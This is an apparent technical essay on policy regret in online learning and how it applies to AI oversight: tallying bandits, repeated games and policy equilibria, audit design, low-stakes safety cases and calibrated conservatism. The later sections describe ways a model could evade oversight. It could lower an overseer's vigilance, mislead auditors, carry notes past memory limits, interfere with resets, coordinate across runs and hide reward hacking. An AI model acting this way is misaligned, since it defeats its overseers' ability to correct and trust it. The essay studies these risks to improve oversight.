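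The tallying bandit avoids this difficulty by making the order of past actions irrelevant. Let $n = m+1$ be the number of rounds that affect the loss, including the current one. If the learner plays action $x$ and has played it $y$ times in those $n$ rounds, its expected loss is $h_x(y)$. The functions $h_x$ are unknown and can have any shape. Malik and colleagues give the examples of an agency that assigns image-labeling tasks to workers who tire, and a video service whose users lose interest in a genre they have seen too often lately. The alternating game is a tallying bandit with $n=2$, $h_x(1)=0$ and $h_x(2)=1$.

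With ten actions and a memory of five, the learner has only 60 numbers to learn, whereas a general fixed function of the last six actions has a million. If the learner observes losses without noise, it can measure each number once and then plan the best sequence, so its complete policy regret is at most $(n+1)k$. With noisy observations, measuring everything before planning gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, because of the same tradeoff as with switching costs.

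Malik and colleagues reach $\sqrt{T}$ by measuring only while playing patterns that might still be the best:

1. Start with every pattern of $\sqrt{T}$ actions, each to be repeated until the end of the game.
2. For each action $x$ and count $y$, choose the surviving pattern in which that combination occurs most often. Repeat it for a while to clear the effects of earlier play, then repeat it as many times again and record the losses.
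3. Combine the estimates of $h_x(y)$ to calculate the average loss of every surviving pattern, including those the learner has not played.
4. Drop the patterns that look clearly worse than the best, double the number of repetitions and return to step 2.

Restricting the search to repeating patterns raises the lowest achievable total loss by at most $(n-1)\sqrt{T}$. One can cut the best sequence into $\sqrt{T}$ pieces of equal length and repeat the piece with the lowest loss $\sqrt{T}$ times. Each repetition adds at most $n-1$ to the loss of the original piece, because only its first $n-1$ rounds have a different past.

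The algorithm's complete policy regret is of order $nk\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{nkT}$. This lower bound is linear in $T$ if $n$ is a fixed fraction of $T$. The upper bound has such large constants that, with two actions, $n=2$ and a 5 percent chance of failure, it falls below $T$ only after about six billion rounds. The algorithm must also compare $k^{\sqrt{T}}$ patterns, which is $2^{1000}$ for two actions and a million rounds. It needs to know $n$, but a version that knows only an upper bound on $n$ keeps the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, with a worse dependence on that bound and on $k$.

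### A game where the two regrets conflict

A stronger comparator makes policy regret harder to keep low, but even the ordinary version can conflict with external regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some games a learner can keep at most one of them sublinear. In the simplest case of their construction, rewritten in terms of losses, the adversary remembers two actions:

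| Previous two actions | Loss if the learner plays 1 | Loss if the learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 |

Action 2 is tempting after two plays of action 1, but it makes the learner lose 1 on each of the next two rounds. Ignoring the first few rounds, three ways of playing give:

| Play | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $T/2$ | $T/2$ | $0$ |
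| Always 2 | $T$ | $0$ | $T/2$ |
| 1, 1, 2, repeated | $2T/3$ | $0$ | $T/6$ |

Each play of 2 adds at least 1/2 to the learner's loss relative to always playing 1, apart from a constant at the end of the game, so a learner with low policy regret must play 1 nearly always. Switching to 2 with the past held fixed would then have saved 1/2 on almost every round, so external regret is about $T/2$.

To keep its external regret low, the learner must almost always play 2 after two plays of 1. It then has a loss of 0 on at most about one round in three and a loss of 1 on almost all the others. Its policy regret is therefore at least about $T/6$, or 167,000 over a million rounds. The published proof gives $T/2$, on the grounds that a learner with low external regret earns almost nothing. The third row of the table is a counterexample to this step, but the theorem still holds because $T/6$ is also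 linear in $T$.

The construction has to treat the two actions differently. The paper's main text describes a symmetric version, in which playing either action twice creates the temptation to play the other. But a learner can then play each action twice in turn and have no regret of either kind.

### Opponents that learn for themselves

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that this conflict may not arise when the opponent pursues its own payoff instead of trying to cause regret. They consider a game in which both players use learning algorithms with low external regret. They also require the algorithms to be stable, meaning that changing the other player's last $m$ actions only slightly changes the algorithm's next action probabilities, and that these changes add up to at most $S(T)$ over the game. For Hedge and EXP3, $S(T)$ is of order $m\sqrt{T}$.

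If player 1 has external regret $R_1(T)$ and its opponent is stable, then player 1's policy regret is at most

$$R_1(T) + \|P_1\|\,S(T),$$

where $\|P_1\|$ measures the size of player 1's payoff matrix. The proof changes player 1's last $m$ actions to the comparator's. A stable opponent barely reacts, so the comparator's payoff stays almost the same as in external regret. Two players who both use Hedge or EXP3 therefore have low regret of both kinds. Tit-for-Tat is not stable, because changing the learner's last action reverses its next move.

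However, this result uses a weaker form of policy regret, in which the comparator replaces only the learner's last $m$ actions on each round. This is the same as standard policy regret when the opponent remembers only $m$ actions, but the two can differ when the opponent runs Hedge or EXP3, which use the whole past.

The Stag Hunt shows how much this can matter. Two players each hunt either stag or hare. Each gets 1.0 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Two Hedge players that start with equal weights settle on hare with low external regret. But a player who had hunted stag from the start would have led a Hedge opponent to do the same, since the opponent would get 1.0 for stag and 0.8 for hare. Over a million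 rounds, the player's payoff would have been nearly 500,000 higher. The weaker form of policy regret misses this gain because changing a few recent actions hardly affects Hedge.

### Policy equilibrium

When both players have low external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, neither player could gain by switching to a constant action while the other kept playing as before. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a policy equilibrium, which also accounts for how the other player would react.

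Suppose each player remembers one action. A strategy for player 1 is then a function $f$ from player 2's last action to player 1's next one, and player 2 has a similar function $g$. Let $\pi$ be a probability distribution over pairs $(f,g)$. Drawing a new pair on every round produces a Markov chain, a random process in which the next pair of actions depends only on the current pair. Let $\sigma$ be a stationary distribution of this chain, meaning that if the current pair of actions follows $\sigma$, so does the next. The distribution $\pi$ is a policy equilibrium if, for some such $\sigma$ and every constant action $a$,

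$$\mathbb{E}_{(a',b')\sim\sigma}\left[u_1(a',b')\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{(f,g)\sim\pi}\left[u_1(a,g(a))\right],$$

and the corresponding condition holds for player 2. Here $u_1$ is player 1's payoff. The right-hand side is what player 1 would earn by always playing $a$, with player 2 reacting to $a$.

Two Tit-for-Tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet this condition. If they start by cooperating, they keep cooperating and get 0.6 each. A player who always defected would face defection in return and get 0.2. Mutual cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who defected would get 1.0 if the other player's cooperation were held fixed.

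If both players have low policy regret, their play approaches the set of policy equilibria. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to some policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria have no such counterpart. The set of policy equilibria can include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so low policy regret alone does not determine how well the players do.

### Repeated policy regret

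Liu and colleagues strengthen the comparator again by letting it react to the opponent. Their measure, repeated policy regret, is

$$J_T(\pi_{1:T}) - \min_{\hat\pi_{1:T}} J_T(\hat\pi_{1:T}),$$

where $J_T$ is the learner's expected total loss. The learner's strategy $\pi_t$ in round $t$ gives its action probabilities after every possible history of both players' moves. The comparator $\hat\pi_t$ is also a strategy of this kind and may change from round to round. The opponents keep their strategies, but their moves change because the history changes.

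Two Tit-for-Tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have linear external regret, but each has a total repeated policy regret of only 0.4. A comparator that defects before the last round gains 0.4 at once, but the opponent copies the defection on the next round. Over the two rounds, the comparator ends up 0.2 worse off if it cooperates on the second round and 0.4 worse off if it defects again. It therefore gains only by defecting on the last round.

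Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear repeated policy regret requires two limits on the comparator. First, the total change in its strategy over all rounds must be sublinear. Otherwise, an opponent can choose the side of a coin that the learner is less likely to guess on each round. The learner then loses at least $T/2$ on average, while a comparator that changes its strategy every round can always guess correctly. Second, the comparator must have imperfect memory. Otherwise, a single fixed strategy could use the length of the history to identify the round and vary its guesses accordingly.

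The opponent must have imperfect memory too. In the counterexample, the opponent's first move signals whether it will copy the learner's first move or do the opposite in the second round. It chooses the signal that makes its own defection at least as likely as cooperation, and from the third round on it repeats its previous move. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the comparator loses at most 1/4 per round from the third round on, while the learner loses at least 3/8 on average. The regret is therefore at least about $T/8$.

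Low repeated policy regret is also hard to compute, because the loss is not convex in the learner's strategy. Liu and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure in their experiments, the sum of the gains from changing the strategy on one round at a time. Two players minimized it in the Stag Hunt, with memories of one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues ran the game 10,000 times from random starting strategies, for 100,000 iterations each, and report that play reached mutual stag hunting, where each player receives 1.0, more often. Their theory does not guarantee this. For two players, their bound on average regret contains a term of $(5\gamma)^{m+1}$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly players react to the past. At the largest value the theorem allows, $\gamma = 1/8$, this term is about 0.15 for a memory of three, however long the game lasts.

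### Whether a fixed memory is too strict

Liu and colleagues consider the usual memory bound too strict for repeated games, and it does exclude opponents like the shopkeeper who never forgives a missed payment. But their own counterexample shows why some restriction has to exclude such opponents. The opponent in that example looks back only one round, yet the learner's first move affects the whole game, much as it does with the first-action adversary.

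They replace the fixed limit with memory that fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the ratio of an action's probabilities after them must lie between $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ and $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$. An opponent can therefore remember everything a little, but its reaction to the most recent move is also limited. With $\gamma = 1/8$ and two actions, the probability of cooperating can differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories, as with 7/15 and 8/15. No $\gamma$ below 1 allows exact Tit-for-Tat, the strategy they use to motivate the new measure, because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. The usual memory bound allows it with $m=1$.

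Another of their algorithms works under a weaker condition, in which opponents may react sharply to the last few rounds of joint play but must give every action some minimum probability. This allows a Tit-for-Tat player that makes the wrong move 10 percent of the time. It also allows a shopkeeper who makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, whether he would normally grant credit or refuse it. A missed payment no longer shuts the customer out forever, because the shopkeeper soon grants credit by mistake and goes back to granting it as long as the customer pays.

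In return, the opponents' strategies must change slowly, and the learner must see their full strategies after each round, including how they would have responded to histories that did not occur. If the total change in the opponents' and comparator's strategies stays bounded, the guaranteed regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ for a fixed memory and number of actions, up to logarithmic factors. Mini-batching achieves $T^{2/3}$ against a weaker comparator, but it needs only the learner's own losses and allows the adversary to change its loss functions arbitrarily from round to round.

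## What the rates imply for oversight that reacts to recent behavior

Developers may keep training an AI model while people use it, and may supervise it more or less closely depending on its recent behavior. The training process is then a learner whose choices affect its later losses. One argument that such training is safe relies on a $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound, and whether the argument works depends on which kind of regret the bound limits.

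### Low-stakes alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In 2021 Paul Christiano described an easier case, low-stakes alignment, in which no small set of decisions can do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) expresses his definition in symbols. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in utility that any single decision can make, and let $d$ be the number of decisions the model makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. A setting is low-stakes if $\rho d$ is small compared with the total value at stake. If the training objective is also perfect, online training can bring total utility to within $O(\rho d\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned system would achieve.

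In online training, developers keep retraining the model on the decisions it faces in use. The model may handle unfamiliar decisions badly at first, but each mistake does at most $\rho$ harm, and retraining corrects the behavior before the harm adds up to much. The developers don't have to anticipate every situation before release, so most of the remaining difficulty lies in finding a good objective. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is proven for convex losses. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so for real models the rate is expected but not proven.

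Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research in a datacenter with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacenter. The agent is trained by debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins.

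Even a well-trained system will get a share $\varepsilon'$ of its answers wrong, and Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of $O(\rho d\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T)$ to allow for this. The second term grows linearly in $T$ and, ignoring constants, overtakes the first after $(d/\varepsilon')^2$ decisions, which is 10,000 if $d = 1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$.

### What a score for the current decision leaves out

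Suppose an AI system writes either long or concise reports for a human reviewer. A long report has a loss of 0.1 and a concise one a loss of 0.3, because the long one covers more. But a long report uses up the reviewer's time, which adds 0.6 to the loss of the next report, whatever its length. The reviewer is an adversary with memory 1, because each loss depends only on the current report and the one before it.

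Over a million rounds, a system that always writes long reports loses about 700,000, while one that always writes concise reports loses 300,000, so the policy regret of always writing long reports is about 400,000. Its external regret is zero, because with the past held fixed, switching to a concise report in any round would have raised that round's loss by 0.2.

Christiano's definition avoids this error because the value of a decision includes everything that follows from it, on the assumption that the system makes aligned decisions from then on. A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let $V_t$ be the expected total loss over the whole game if the learner makes the first $t$ decisions and the comparator makes the rest. Then $V_0$ is the comparator's loss, $V_T$ is the learner's, and policy regret is

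$$V_T - V_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_t - V_{t-1}\right).$$

Each term compares the learner's decision in round $t$ with the decision the comparator would make after the same past, with the comparator making all later decisions in both cases. We can therefore judge each decision separately, given the learner's actual past, as long as its score includes its effect on later rounds. If the comparator always writes concise reports, a long report scores 0.7 and a concise one scores 0.3.

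Such scores are hard to obtain because someone has to know how the reviewer would have treated the following reports. The low-stakes argument's assumption of a perfect objective includes this knowledge. That is why its regret bound can be $\sqrt{T}$, even though a learner with bandit or full-information feedback can't do better than about $T^{2/3}$ against a general adversary with memory.

### Two ways to assign the roles

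No alignment research seems to have applied policy regret to oversight so far, so the mapping below is an inference from the theorems. Either party can be the learner:

| | Training process as learner | Overseer as learner |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the policy the model follows in a round | the audit rule in a round, such as the share of outputs to check |
| Loss | harm and poor work, including the effects of sanctions | the cost of checking plus the harm from missed violations |
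| Adversary | the overseer and anything else that determines the loss | the model |
| Memory $m$ | the number of earlier policies that still affect the loss | the number of earlier audit rules that still affect the model's behavior |
| Comparator | one policy from the start, with the overseer reacting to it | one audit rule from the start, with the model reacting to it |

When the training process is the learner, the loss has to measure actual harm. If the loss is only the overseer's score, a policy can reduce policy regret by making the overseer less vigilant, which improves its scores but not its work. External regret doesn't account for a policy's influence on later scores, so policy regret can be the riskier standard when the score is flawed.

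Researchers have already studied the overseer as a learner, with people in the model's place. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2011) considers a hospital that audits how its employees use patient records. Audits take up staff time, but violations that outsiders discover can lead to lawsuits and damage the hospital's reputation. An employee may behave for a while after the hospital has punished several violations, so audits affect later behavior. The paper assumes that each employee adapts to the audits for a fixed number of rounds and then leaves, and that the replacement starts afresh.

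In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the agents see the current audit rule and respond only to it, choosing the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. Because earlier audit rules don't affect their response, the auditor faces an oblivious adversary in the sense used here, however strategic the agents are. The auditor can run EXP3 on a short list of critical audit rules and keep its regret to order $\sqrt{T}$.

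*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that the regret of learning to audit can grow as $\log T$, $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^{2/3}$, depending on how the agents' gains from gaming the system are distributed. The $T^{2/3}$ rate arises when the gains cluster at certain values, each of which the auditor has to locate, and does not depend on memory. The paper assumes new agents in every round and warns that returning agents could mislead the auditor by temporarily gaming the system less than they would like.

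*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) allows for a returning agent whose response may depend on the full history. The principal, which sets the rules, measures its regret against a fixed rule, taking into account how the agent would have behaved under that rule. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, call this a strong form of policy regret and reduce its dependence on the number of possible states of the world from exponential to linear.

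This approach assumes that the agent learns competently for its own benefit, rather than that its memory is limited. Roughly, the agent has low swap regret and knows little more than the principal about what will happen next. A model that accepts losses now to mislead its auditors might violate the low-swap-regret assumption.

### How much one action can matter

If the adversary has memory $m$, the action in round $s$ affects only the losses $f_s, \dots, f_{s+m}$. Suppose one changes that action and leaves all later actions as they were. Each of these $m+1$ losses lies between 0 and 1 and can change by at most 1, so the total changes by at most

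$$m + 1.$$

Changing $n$ actions changes the total loss by at most $n(m+1)$. With a memory of 10, it takes at least 910 changed actions to add 10,000 (one percent of the maximum) to the loss of a million-round game. A short memory thus implies low stakes in Christiano's sense, with $\rho$ at most $m+1$ when the comparator repeats one action. Buhl and colleagues similarly write $Z$ for the number of bad actions that effective research sabotage would require, and argue that an agent with a low enough error rate cannot take that many in one run.

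A permanent sanction removes the memory limit. If a single act makes the overseer withdraw a permission for good, that act can raise the loss by 1 in every later round, and regret is again linear, as it is against the first-action adversary. A permanent ban is less of an obstacle to learning if developers announce it clearly in advance than if the system discovers it only by triggering it.

The memory limit has to apply to the outside world as well as the overseer. If an agent deletes the only copy of a dataset, the damage persists even if the overseer forgets the incident the next day. The bound of $m+1$ is in units of the worst possible loss in one round, so it is reassuring only if that loss is tolerable.

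Stakes can also be low without a memory limit. In Arora's model of fading memory, changing one policy moves the opponent's internal state by a total of at most 2 over the whole game, so the opponent's responses change by a total of at most $2L_g$. A memory that fades more slowly spreads the effect over more episodes but doesn't increase these bounds.

Hu and colleagues' limit on reactions is looser. If changing the past can change the losses over $T$ rounds by at most $C_E\sqrt{T}$, one early action may change the total by as much as $1 + C_E\sqrt{T}$. For $C_E = 1$ and a million rounds, this is 1,001, or about 0.1 percent of the maximum loss. Policy regret stays of order $\sqrt{T}$ under this condition, although substituting $1 + C_E\sqrt{T}$ for $\rho$ in the low-stakes formula would give a useless bound of order $T$.

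### How many rounds the guarantees require

Suppose the learner has two actions and wants an average regret of at most 0.01. Against an oblivious adversary, EXP3's bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ reaches this target when

$$T = \frac{7k\ln k}{0.01^2} \approx 97{,}000.$$

For a mini-batched version of EXP3, the bound on average policy regret is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7k\ln k\;\tau}{T}} + \frac{m}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{T}.$$

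The last term is small. Without it, the block length that reaches a target $\epsilon$ in the fewest rounds is $\tau = 3m/\epsilon$, and the number of rounds is

$$T \approx \frac{27}{4}\cdot\frac{7k\ln k\; m}{\epsilon^3}.$$

With a memory of 10 and a target of 0.01, the learner uses blocks of 3,000 rounds and needs about 656 million rounds once the last term is included. With the block length that Arora and colleagues recommend for an unknown $m$, it would need about 12.9 billion.

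| Memory | Rounds for average regret 0.1 | Rounds for average regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 97,000 |
| 1 | 66,000 | 66 million |
| 10 | 660,000 | 656 million |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because they mark where the known upper bound falls below the target. A particular overseer may be much easier to learn against. For a target of 0.01, the coin-flip argument from the section on switching costs shows only that the worst case requires about 1,600 rounds. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound is too weak at this scale to raise that number.

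Reaching a target of $\epsilon$ takes about $65.5/\epsilon^3$ reaction windows for two actions, however rounds are counted. Suppose an overseer reacts to the previous day's behavior. If each day is a round, then $m = 1$ and a target of 0.01 takes about 66 million days. If the model gives 10 million answers a day and each answer is a round, then $m$ is 10 million and the same target still takes about 66 million days. Even a target of 0.1 would take 180 years with a daily window. The guarantee can therefore be relevant in practice only when the overseer reacts within seconds or minutes, as an automated monitor might.

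### Consequences for the design of oversight

Even when the guarantee is unattainable, the proofs suggest how to compare policies. A developer should hold each policy for longer than the reaction window and ignore the earliest results from each period. In the report-writing example, a system that alternates between styles incurs losses of 0.1 for long reports and 0.9 for concise ones. If it holds each style for three rounds, both average 0.5. Concise reports have the lower average loss only if each style is held for at least four rounds, or at least two if the developer discards the first round of each period.

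Long blocks conflict with the low-stakes argument, which favors retraining quickly. In the formula $O(\rho d\sqrt{T})$, a longer delay $d$ increases the possible damage, and a block of 3,000 rounds keeps a bad policy in use for that long. Developers would want a way to end a trial early if the results are alarming. Arora's algorithm for partially observable games can also stop early, but its stopping rule relies on the opponent's reaction rule being fixed.

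Many training methods have a grader compare several outputs for the same task. This gives nearly full information, but it does not show how supervision would have developed if the system had produced the other outputs all along. After a long report, a grader who knows how tired the reviewer is would assign 0.7 to another long report and 0.9 to a concise one. Developers could learn how supervision would have developed after a history of concise reports by running separate copies of the system, each with its own reviewer and history.

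They could also write the overseer's reaction rule as a procedure they can simulate. If the simulation gives them every action's loss $f_t(y, \dots, y)$, the shrinking dartboard bound on average regret, from the section on feedback, falls to 0.01 after about 281,000 rounds with a memory of 10, compared with 656 million for mini-batching.

An overseer who reacts by the same rule throughout is easier to learn against, provided that outside conditions are also stable. But developers often change the rule. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle of "evaluator–policy co-adaptation", in which developers retrain reward models, rewrite written principles and strengthen AI judges, then optimize the model against the new version. The mini-batching guarantee still holds when the rule changes, but the guarantees of the faster methods for fixed rules don't. Developers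 could schedule revisions between trials so that each comparison takes place under one rule. But a stable rule's weaknesses are also easier to learn to exploit, and the survey warns that a model may respond to better monitoring by hiding the same behavior.

Both sides learn at once in this cycle, so neither column of the table describes it completely. The repeated policy regret of Liu and colleagues comes closer because it lets all players' strategies change over time, but it still requires limits on their memory.

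An overseer who is learning which audits work has another reason to change rules slowly. Collina and colleagues cite a result by Haghtalab and colleagues about agents who value the present more than the future. Such an agent gains little by misleading an overseer who is slow to act on new information, so it behaves almost as if only the current round mattered. The delay would not deter a model that cares equally about all future rounds.

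### Objections to the mapping

Real overseers are rarely worst-case adversaries. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound uses losses set by a multi-scale random walk, which is not how a human reviewer sets them, so the bound probably exaggerates the difficulty for a training process. This argument is weaker when the overseer is the learner and the model is the opponent, because a capable model might have reasons to keep its auditors uncertain. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors their judges will miss, so they deliberately treat each error as if it had the worst consequences the system could cause.

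A second difficulty is that a retrained model may have no memory limit. Each update to its weights can preserve a trace of earlier audits, and later training may not erase it. Limiting what the model can see doesn't necessarily help. Blocki and colleagues point out that an opponent who sees only a sliding window of recent events can act in ways that remind it of older ones, and that low regret is then impossible. For example, a model that can read only its last ten tasks could leave itself a note about the first audit and keep copying it forward.

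Blocki and colleagues avoid this problem by having the opponent forget everything at fixed intervals, as when one temporary employee replaces another. The resets in Buhl and colleagues' datacenter could serve the same purpose. But Buhl and colleagues note that a system might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model. The weights also carry information from one run to the next if developers keep them from online training. It may then be more realistic to assume that the influence of old audits fades than that the model forgets them completely after $m$ rounds.

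Low regret also proves little if the comparator is bad. If every audit rule on the overseer's list checks only finished papers, while the model falsifies the underlying data, the overseer could have zero policy regret and still miss every violation. Similarly, a training process with low regret against ten unsafe policies may have found only the least unsafe one.

### Asking for help and calibrated conservatism

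Buhl and colleagues say that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm, because developers can't rely on correcting errors by retraining. Even very low average regret is then too weak a guarantee. A system with a 0.01 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore uses the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent observes none of these payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

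Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This holds even under "local generalization", their assumption that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. But if the mentor's policy also comes from a class that is learnable in standard online learning, total regret and the rate of questions both tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

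Asking questions helps with permanent damage because the agent can learn about the damage without causing it. Against the first-action adversary, a single question in round 1 would suffice if the mentor knew a safe first action. But the guarantee doesn't account for every reaction, because it evaluates the mentor and the agent on the same sequence of situations, even though the mentor's actions might have led to different ones. The mentor's policy is also fixed, so this overseer doesn't become stricter or more lenient in response to recent behavior.

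Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, dispense with the comparator and limit the average loss itself. Several overseers score each action a system proposes, and the system chooses the action with the highest

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a).$$

Here $U$ is the system's own estimate of the action's value in situation $s$, and $\Delta$ measures how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. After observing the loss $\ell_t$, the method updates the weight on caution:

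$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. Adding up these updates over $T$ rounds shows that the average loss equals $\alpha$ plus the total change in $\lambda$ divided by $\eta T$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and never exceeds 10, and $\eta = 0.1$, the average loss is at most $\alpha + 100/T$. It is within 0.01 of the target after 10,000 rounds, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

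Because this guarantee concerns the losses that actually occur, it accounts for every reaction of the overseer and doesn't require deciding which past to assign to a comparator. It doesn't ensure useful work, though, since a system that always chose a safe baseline would also meet the target. Overman and Bayati tested the method on software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent set up to be adversarially misaligned, and on text-based games, where it reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In both tests the violation rates were close to the targets. The software tasks were independent of one another, so they don't show how well the method works when supervision depends on earlier behavior.

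The method requires the baseline to become safe eventually, meaning that once $\lambda$ is high enough, its average loss over any window of $K$ rounds is at most some level $\alpha_{\text{safe}}$. The window must be longer when the overseer has memory. Suppose the baseline may lose 1 per round for up to $m$ rounds, until the overseer has forgotten earlier actions, and loses nothing after that. Its average loss over the window can then be as high as $m/K$, so with $m = 10$ and $\alpha_{\text{safe}} = 0.01$, $K$ must be at least 1,000. If one early action causes a permanent loss of 1 per round, even for the baseline, no window is long enough.
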